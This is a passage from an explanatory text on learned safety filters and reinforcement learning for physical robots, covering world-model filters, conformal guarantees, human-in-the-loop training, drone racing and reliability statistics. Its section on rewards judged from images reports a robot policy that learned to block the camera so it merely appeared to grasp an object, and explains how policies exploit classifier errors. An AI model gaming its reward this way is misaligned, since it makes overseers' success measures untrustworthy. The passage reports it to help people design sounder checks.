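A discount factor below 1 ensures that the equation has a single solution and that repeated updates will reach it, but it also makes the filter give less weight to distant failures. For example, a robot might be in a corridor where every position has a margin of 0.3 but it can't avoid a failure with a margin of −0.2 at the end. With γ = 0.9, the value one step before the failure is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.15. Four steps before, it is −0.03, and five steps before, it is +0.005, so the filter would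 wrongly treat that position as safe. With γ = 0.99, this mistake first appears 51 steps before the failure. Filters usually also require the value to exceed a small positive threshold, which catches some of these cases.

### Learning a filter from images

The margin for a limit such as "don't spill the candy" is hard to write as a formula, so Nakamura and colleagues learn it from images labeled safe or failed. A classifier takes the latent vector and outputs the margin m, with a loss of max(0, δ − m) for each safe image and max(0, δ + m) for each failed one. With δ = 0.1, a failed image adds 0.4 to the loss if its margin is 0.3 and nothing if its margin is −0.3.

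The algorithm then learns V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The world model can predict failures only if its training data includes some recordings of them. In a simple driving task, each practice run starts from a recorded image and stops after 25 predicted steps, before the predictions drift too far from the training data.

The learned filter distinguished safe from unsafe situations with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed dangers and no false alarms. It reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. In qualitative trials on a real robot arm, the filter corrected a person's remote-controlled movements before the candy spilled, including with bag colors and backgrounds that weren't in the training data.

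Even a perfect solution of the equation would protect the robot only from failures that the world model can predict and the classifier can recognize. In another driving example, a car has to avoid two regions, but the training data contain no examples of it entering one of them. The model predicts that a car inside that region will jump to a safe place outside it, so a filter based on this prediction would let the car drive in.

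Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address this problem by training several networks to predict the next latent vector and measuring how much they disagree:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. For a few possible outcomes with probabilities p, it is −ln Σp². Suppose two networks predict whether a tower of blocks will fall. If both give a 50% chance, so does their average, and u = 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, because both predict that the outcome is random. If one gives a 100% chance and the other 0%, their average is still 50%, but neither prediction has any spread, so u = 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. The filter treats only the second case as a sign that the model lacks data. It replaces the margin m(z) with min{m(z), κ·(ε − u)},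 where κ is a positive constant, so any step where u exceeds ε counts as a failure.

Seo and colleagues choose ε by conformal prediction, which relies on ranks. Suppose 99 held-out scores and one new score are drawn independently from the same distribution. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the held-out scores is 5%. Consecutive steps of a recording depend on each other, so they calibrate on whole recordings, which they assume are independent and come from the same distribution as the training data.

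This guarantee limits false alarms by ensuring that the filter treats most familiar steps as familiar, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps fall below the threshold. The networks also share one encoder, so a hazard missing from the latent vector won't make them disagree. In the reported experiments, the filter worked in simulation and on a real robot arm, including a task in which a person plays Jenga by remote control. Most of the ways a Jenga tower can fall don't appear in the training data.

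### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The simplest filters switch completely to a fallback policy whenever the task policy proposes something unsafe. The fallback policy has no interest in finishing the task, so the robot may stop working. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, choose the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

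Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α·(Q(z, safest action) − ε)

where Q(z, a) is the safety value after taking action a. If the safest action has a value of 0.45, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85, any action with a value of at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.39 is acceptable.

This only works if Q distinguishes slightly safer actions from slightly riskier ones. A classifier's margin tends to jump sharply at the edge of failure, so most actions get nearly the same value until it is too late for a small correction. The researchers therefore added a penalty that makes the margin change gradually. They also trained Q on a mixture of actions from the fallback policy and from a policy doing the task. Without the task policy's actions, Q is unreliable for the actions it has to evaluate.

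The bag-of-candy experiment tested the filters on a real robot arm, using a policy that had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each row of the table covers 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, ordinary margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
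| Barrier function, gradual margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm then failed to lift the bag in those trials. With the gradual margin, it succeeded in most of them. Most of the remaining failures to lift probably happened because the correction moved the arm into positions that the task policy couldn't continue from.

There were no spills in 60 trials, but the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%, and the bag started in only three arrangements. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, because its encoder, world model and value function are all learned.

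### Which encoder to build a filter on

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, built filters on five pretrained encoders. Two were versions of DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabeled images. One keeps a vector for each image patch, and the other keeps a single summary vector. The researchers tested each encoder both frozen and with further training on the safety value, in 50 simulated episodes per task.

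The table shows results for a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car has to reach a goal without entering hazards. The car's driving policy had learned to reach goals with no penalty for entering hazards. The first number is the average count of steps in violation per episode, and the second is the share of episodes in which the car reached the goal.

| Encoder | Frozen | Trained further |
|---|---|---|
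| DINOv2, summary vector | 48.6; 44% | 30.7; 26% |
| DINOv2, all patches | 57.7; 20% | 35.8; 26% |
| VC-1 | 53.5; 38% | 19.4; 24% |
| R3M | 73.4; 86% | 48.5; 32% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.8; 42% | 19.7; 20% |

Without a filter, the car spent 61.1 steps in violation and always reached the goal. The filter with the fewest violations removed about two thirds of them but kept the car from its goal in three quarters of the episodes. With a frozen R3M encoder, the filter made violations more common. *SafeDreamer* reports nearly zero cost on the same benchmark, but the two methods aren't directly comparable because *SafeDreamer* trains the policy itself to avoid hazards, while a filter has to correct a policy that ignores them.

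Filters did better on other tasks. In one, a simulated humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. An R3M filter that had received further training reduced violations from 4.98 to 0.44 steps per episode and raised success from 36% to 50%. A VC-1 filter that had also received further training reduced violations to 1.74 steps, but the humanoid never completed the task.

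Further training reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons across three tasks. It can also make the world model useless, because that model learned to predict the old encoder's latent vectors. Tabbara and colleagues therefore had the filters that received further training judge each action directly from the current latent vector, without predicting the next one.

They also found that a good failure classifier doesn't guarantee a good filter. A filter has to predict failures, which requires more information than recognizing them. On the car task, the further trained version of DINOv2 with all patches had one of the highest correlations between its margin and the true distance to hazards, at 0.93, but its filter allowed nearly twice as many violations as the best filter.

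### Limits that a color camera cannot show

An encoder can't recover information that the sensor doesn't record. Kim and colleagues, who ran the hot-pan experiment described earlier, tested two such cases on a real robot arm.

In the first, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter with color and infrared cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one with only the color camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

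They estimated that a color image removes 22% of the uncertainty about safety and an infrared image removes 80%. A simple classifier using the color images was right 87% of the time, but this figure makes the color camera look better than it is because most images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, the classifier's accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then trained another world model that received only color images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though color images still revealed little about the temperature. It lifted the pan earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera did. The extra training plausibly taught the model that lifting a pan cools it, but not how to tell how hot the pan is at a given moment.

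In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it was not supposed to spill any. A color camera can show a spill, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the color-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

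Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to set each model's threshold so that it would allow about 12% of spills. With full bottles, both filters allowed a spill in 14% of 50 trials. With empty bottles, the filter with the touch sensor allowed the arm to pour in 60% of trials, compared with 18% for the color-only filter. The color-only filter had less information and matched the other's spill rate by refusing many harmless movements.

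### Measuring needless refusals

Sometimes the encoder discards a hazard that the camera shows. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse as a result. They group recorded actions with known outcomes into cells, so that each cell holds similar actions with similar latent vectors. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazardous action.

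Suppose one cell contains 60 safe actions and no hazards, and another contains 40 safe actions and one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can stop the hazard only by refusing the whole second cell. It therefore refuses at least 40 of the 100 safe actions, which is the overlap. A filter that distinguishes between actions within a cell could refuse fewer safe actions, unless the actions' latent vectors are identical.

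The experiments compared three filter designs in a simulated maze where a ball rolls to a goal past a block. The ball's position and speed are available as numbers, but only the camera shows the block. In the first design, the filter uses the world model's latent vector. In the second, the world model also learns to predict the safety labels. The third adds a separate encoder that learns from the safety labels alone. Each filter's conformal threshold was set to accept about 2% of hazards.

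| Filter's input | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Episodes ending in a contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0% | 100% | 72% | 48% |
| World model's latent vector | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Same, trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

The separate encoder's filter blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two, and the ball reached as many goals with it as with no filter. The ball also made more contacts with this filter than with the others, mainly with walls. The other filters had fewer contacts partly because they often stopped the ball early. In the runs to the goal, the separate encoder's filter used a somewhat stricter classifier than in the measurement of blocked safe actions.

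To check whether each encoder kept information about the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. In each pair, the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter distinguished the scenes in none of the pairs, the second in 10%, and the separate encoder's filter in 86%. The world model learns partly by inferring which actions moved the ball. Inverse models, which learn this way, can discard information about things the agent doesn't influence, so the world model's encoder may have discarded information about the block. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

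Training the world model on the safety labels barely helped, but this was tested with only one loss weight and one training run. The information the separate encoder keeps can't fully explain its advantage, because the same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the true positions of the ball and block, compared with 16% with the separate encoder. The study covers one maze and one world model.

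### What conformal guarantees assume

In the maze, the threshold was the 11th lowest score among 598 hazardous actions that the classifier hadn't trained on. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above this threshold. By the same reasoning about ranks, a new hazard from the same distribution has an 11/599 (1.8%) chance of scoring below it.

The calculation doesn't depend on the quality of the encoder or the classifier, but it requires the new hazard to resemble the old ones. The 598 hazards came from random actions, while a planner chooses its actions. Mootz and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the guarantee to chosen actions. The guarantee also needs a fallback that works. Braking always stopped the ball safely, but a robot carrying a full tray might spill it by stopping.

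Nath and colleagues apply conformal prediction to a whole planned movement. Their planner predicts a path through the latent space and surrounds each step with a region large enough to contain the likely prediction errors. These regions form a tube, which the planner keeps away from latent vectors that a classifier marks as violating a limit. They state as a theorem that the real latent vectors stay inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

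To cover every step, the method divides the allowed failure probability δ among the steps. With δ = 5% and 20 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.25%, and the calibration needs at least 399 recorded errors. With fewer, the formula makes the tube infinitely wide.

The guarantee depends on prediction errors during use resembling the recorded ones. To make that more likely, the researchers calibrated on movements with random starts and goals and kept the tube within the region where most of the calibration vectors lie.

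The theorem also assumes that the error regions calculated along the planned path are large enough for the states the robot visits, which may be slightly off that path. It assumes too that the controller can handle all such errors in a linear approximation of the world model.

Even if all this is true, the theorem guarantees only that latent vectors stay inside a tube. Whether the tube avoids real collisions depends on the classifier, which has its own conformal threshold. The researchers calibrated that threshold on images they rendered in a simulator, where the correct labels are known.

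The experiments tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with 35 different starts and goals for each. The table shows the share of episodes in which each method stayed within the limit.

| Method | Arm with a limited joint angle | Cube kept below 9 cm | Rope moved around an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same planner without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
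| Reachability filter of the 2025 type | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No safety limit | 0% | 0% | 54% |

Allowing for prediction errors clearly helped on the second and third tasks. The reachability filter, a competing method, performed poorly, but Nath and colleagues used their own version of it, and better tuning might have improved its results. They also used two real robot arms to stretch a rope, but with a planner that had no safety limits, so the guarantee has not yet been tested on hardware.

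A filter can also meet an overall guarantee while failing often on one kind of hazard. In the maze, the filter that used the world model's latent vector accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15% of those involving the block. A developer who wanted a separate limit for hazards involving pedestrians would have to calibrate the filter on recordings of such hazards. Keeping the chance of accepting one of these hazards below 0.1% would take at least 999 recordings, and few developers could collect that many safely outside a simulator.

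## Trials on physical robots

On a physical robot, every practice attempt takes real time, and someone usually has to put the objects back afterwards. Researchers therefore give the policy human demonstrations to start from, or train it in a simulator and then transfer it to the hardware.

### Learning with a person at the controls

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trained robot arms directly on real tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a computer motherboard, fitting a timing belt over pulleys and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The system receives images from cameras on the arms' wrists, and from side cameras where the wrist view isn't enough. It crops the images, shrinks them to 128 by 128 pixels and encodes them with a network pretrained on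 ImageNet. The policy can also receive sensor readings, such as the gripper's position and the forces on it.

Before training, a person records 20 to 30 demonstrations by remote control. During training, an operator watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from. The system stores the demonstrations and corrections in a replay memory and draws half of each training batch from it. The policy learns from Q values estimated on the whole batch, not by copying the human's actions, so a faster movement that the robot discovers gets a higher value than the demonstrated one.

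Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt task took 6. The trained policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks. Policies that learned by imitation from comparable amounts of human data succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. The table shows how much the human help mattered on three of the tasks.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
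|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Demonstrations were enough for flipping but not for the dashboard task, in which two arms have to grasp a part, lift it and line up several pins at once.

In tasks that involved contact, a conventional controller limited the learned policy's commands so that the arm could try random actions without damaging the equipment.

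Luo and colleagues also moved the motherboard during insertion and forced the grippers open. The policies followed the moving target or grasped the object again, but the researchers present these tests as examples and give no success rates. The disturbances changed the positions of things without changing their appearance. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes HIL-SERL and related methods for not explicitly considering visual robustness. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how the policies would perform under different lighting.

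### Rewards judged from images

A simulator can calculate whether a memory card is in its slot, but a physical robot needs another way to check. HIL-SERL trains a network, called a success classifier, to detect from camera images whether the task is complete. An operator steers the robot by remote control to collect the training data, about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, in around five minutes. The policy receives its main reward when the classifier detects success.

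Luo and colleagues report that these classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate. If the test images have the same mix of successes and failures as the training images, a classifier that labeled every image a failure would be 83% accurate. One that labeled every success correctly but mislabeled 6% of the failures as successes would be 95% accurate.

False acceptances matter because the policy has many chances to produce one. Suppose an attempt produces 50 images, the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of images that show failure, and a single accepted image earns the reward. If the errors were independent, about 40% of failed attempts would earn the reward. Real errors tend to cluster in images that look alike, so most failed attempts may produce none at first. But once an attempt produces such an image, training makes the actions that led to it more likely.

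In a 2017 experiment by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and a network learned the reward from their choices. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

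A success classifier with one camera has the same weakness, because a card held in front of a slot can look like a card in the slot. A second camera at another angle makes the two easier to tell apart. Luo and colleagues also collect extra examples when a classifier accepts failures. But someone has to notice the failures first, and a policy can reach positions that no operator thought to record.

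Counting successes with the classifier that gave the reward would hide such mistakes, so a trial needs a separate check. Luo and colleagues ran the policies for the motherboard's parts one after another and then switched the computer on. It booted, which it could not have done if the memory card had only looked in place.

### Practice after imitation

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used people instead of a classifier to judge success in *π\*0.6*. They trained a successor to the vision-language-action model π0.5 to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso with two robot arms. The model receives images from three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist, along with the positions of the joints and grippers.

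The model was trained first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of the task itself. The robot then practiced, making some attempts alone and others while an expert watched and took over to correct mistakes. People labeled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

The reward is −1 for every step, plus a large penalty if the attempt ends in failure. A value network learns to predict the total, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. Suppose it predicts −100 and then, 50 steps later, −30. The attempt has gained

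−50 + (−30) − (−100) = 20 steps

compared with the first prediction. This gain is the advantage of the actions taken in between. During training, the model's input includes a label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold. The model can therefore learn from bad attempts without treating them as examples to follow, and the developers run it with the label set to positive. They also mark every human correction as positive, which assumes that the expert always acts well.

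Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. Final success rates were around 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured with button-up shirts.

Practice could also remove a particular fault. After learning from demonstrations, the policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. The researchers ran two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, without corrections or new demonstrations, and the policy then folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. However, they knew which fault they wanted to remove and counted it as a failure.

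Physical Intelligence ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight. The run could still have included failures, since a policy with a 90% success rate fails on one espresso in ten.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on people for labels, corrections and resets. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, written in late 2026, Vedder argues that people can't keep correcting robots by hand for every new task, and that researchers still have to find out how to make reinforcement learning work for robots. Vedder predicts that the winning approach will be to recreate real situations in a conventional simulator, train there, and transfer the policy back to the robot.

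### From a simulator to an X-ray laboratory

Before many experiments, physicists have to turn a crystal until one of its symmetry axes lines up with an X-ray beam. The crystal scatters the beam into a pattern of spots on a detector, and an expert judges from the pattern which way to turn it. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this task. A policy chooses two rotation angles from each X-ray image, and a robot arm turns the crystal. The policy learned entirely in simulation, without demonstrations.

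The reward at step t was

100 · (previous angle from the target − new angle) / (starting angle · √t)

with a bonus of 100 for coming within five degrees of the target in 50 steps or fewer. If the crystal starts 40 degrees away, a turn that brings it 10 degrees closer earns 25 on the first step but only 12.5 on the fourth. The simulator calculates these angles exactly, so the policy can't earn the reward with a pattern that merely looks right.

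To prepare the policy for real crystals, the researchers varied the simulator's settings during training, a technique called domain randomization. They changed the crystal's dimensions and its distance from the detector, shifted the spots, removed some and added false ones. On the real instrument, software found the spots in each detector image and redrew them as plain dots in an 84 by 84 picture, just as in the simulator. This removed much of the difference between simulated and real images before the policy received them.

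The researchers made 50 runs with a cubic crystal and 25 with each of two less symmetric crystals. Alignment took one or two more steps on average than in simulation. This comparison measures speed and doesn't show how often a run would fail.

The policy can't detect when it has finished, so either a person or a classifier trained on simulated patterns has to stop it. In one real image, the classifier detected an alignment that wasn't there. Oppliger and colleagues describe such errors as rare and suggest ignoring any judgment with a probability below 95%. The policy wasn't trained on the classifier's judgments, so it couldn't learn to exploit these errors.

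Unfamiliar crystals could also lead the policy to the wrong target. In simulation, a policy trained on simple cubic crystals aligned face-centered cubic crystals with the intended axis in only about 22% of runs, and with a different symmetry axis in the rest. It aligned body-centered crystals with a wrong axis almost every time. Like the agents that went to the corner of the maze instead of the cheese, it could still navigate but went to the wrong place. Training on all three types of crystal corrected this.

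### Drones that fly by camera

Human drone racers steer by video from a camera on the drone, and an end-to-end policy likewise turns images directly into commands. According to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), no such method had yet worked in the real world. The reasons included poor generalization to new environments, heavy computation and worse performance than systems built from separate parts.

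In *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (2024), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues flew a real drone through gates at up to 40 km/h. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning on a simplified picture of the scene, and it made no explicit estimate of the drone's position. *Dream to Fly* (2025) used DreamerV3 and reached 9 meters per second (32 km/h) on a real drone, but its policy received computer-rendered images instead of camera video. The policy in *SkyDreamer* (2025) controlled the motors directly and reached 21 meters per second (76 km/h). It received masks that marked the gates and left out most of what an ordinary camera picture contains.

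*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the Delft University of Technology system that won the 2025 Abu Dhabi drone race. The system completely separates vision from control. One network, trained on labeled pictures without reinforcement learning, marks the gates in each camera image. Other software locates the gates' corners and estimates the drone's position from the gates' known size and layout and from motion sensor readings. A small policy network, trained with PPO in simulation, receives this estimate instead of images and turns it into motor commands 500 times a second.

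The drone reached about 100 km/h and beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. The results table lists no finishing times for its human opponents in those heats or for the drone in the final.

The most reliable of the team's controllers completed 38 of 43 flights. A faster one, which won the time trial, completed 5 of 7. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones less well because the simulator didn't accurately model errors in the position estimate.

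The team could trace failures because the system has separate parts. The faster controller crashed twice, both times because the acceleration exceeded the motion sensor's range and corrupted the position estimate. A corrected estimator accurately predicted the drone's path into the gate when the researchers used it to reprocess a recording. With the correction, the drone completed all three of its flights. This is only modest evidence, because a drone with an even chance of crashing on each flight would complete all three one time in eight.

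Electrical interference damaged between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone could finish the course with half its images damaged, because the network that detects gates detected nothing in the damaged areas and later checks rejected implausible positions. The drone crashed in two of the flights, once after the camera failed completely and once with 75% of the images damaged.

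In a race with four drones on the track, the system's drone flew into another team's drone. No part of the system detected other drones, so the policy's input didn't include them, and more training of the policy couldn't have prevented the collision.

Other competitors also used the gates to estimate position, including the third-placed team in Abu Dhabi, which describes its system in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). *Robust Tightly-Coupled Filter-Based Monocular Visual-Inertial State Estimation and Graph-Based Evaluation* (2026) presents another such system, which flew at more than 20 meters per second on the drone used in the January 2026 season. This approach suits a race, where every gate has a known shape and position, but a delivery robot can't rely on similar landmarks to locate the people around it.

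### Cars and their accidents

In 2018, the British company Wayve used DDPG to train a real car to follow a lane using images from a single camera. The network started with random weights and learned in a few training episodes. The reward was the distance the car traveled before the safety driver took over, so the driver's interventions both prevented accidents and determined what the policy learned. Following a lane involves few of the decisions that make driving dangerous, such as whether to yield to a pedestrian.

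Road accidents are harder to use as evidence about reinforcement learning, because a driving system can combine learned perception, imitation, hand-written rules and a human supervisor, and any of these can fail. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It did not attribute the crash to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the crash should not be counted as a failure of one.

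Investigators could attribute a crash to such a policy only if the car had recorded the images, the actions the policy proposed and any changes other components made to those actions. The Delft team could explain its crashes because it had such recordings.

### What a run of successes can establish

HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 trials don't show that the policy never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 100 successes in a row is

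(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A policy that fails 3% of the time has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, chance of completing 100 independent trials without a failure. That chance is 5% when the failure rate is 2.95%, so 100 trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. More generally, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

The 1,200 successful trials across the 12 tasks put the upper limit on their average failure rate at 0.25%, but the rate for a single task could still be close to 3%. Luo and colleagues also had their robot assemble a complete shelf ten times without failure, allowing up to two attempts at each part. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

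Small samples leave failure rates uncertain. One Delft controller completed 38 of 43 flights, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate of about 4% to 25%. A faster one completed 5 of 7, which gives an interval of about 4% to 71%. These flights alone can't establish that the faster controller was less reliable.

To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each attempt at assembling a box took the full ten minutes that Amin and colleagues allow, a single robot would need 5,000 hours, or more than 200 days of continuous work. The developer would have to repeat the trials after every retraining, as with tests of an agent's goal.

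The calculation, like the conformal guarantees for safety filters, is valid only if later use resembles the trials. Luo and colleagues varied the starting positions, but only within ranges they chose.

A failure rate doesn't measure harm. In box assembly, the policy usually failed by running out of time. In espresso making, dropping equipment, spilling coffee and finishing late all count equally as failures. The failure rate could therefore fall while dangerous failures became more common.

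Most of these results come from the people who built the systems. They chose the tasks, decided what counted as success and, in the Delft team's case, attributed most of the reliable controller's mishaps to development or hardware problems. The Abu Dhabi organizers provided a partial check by choosing the track and timing the races. Other laboratories can also rerun published methods. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, running HIL-SERL's public code, adapted to a different robot. But if HIL-SERL does worse there than in its developers' trials, the cause could be the new tasks, the robot or less careful tuning.
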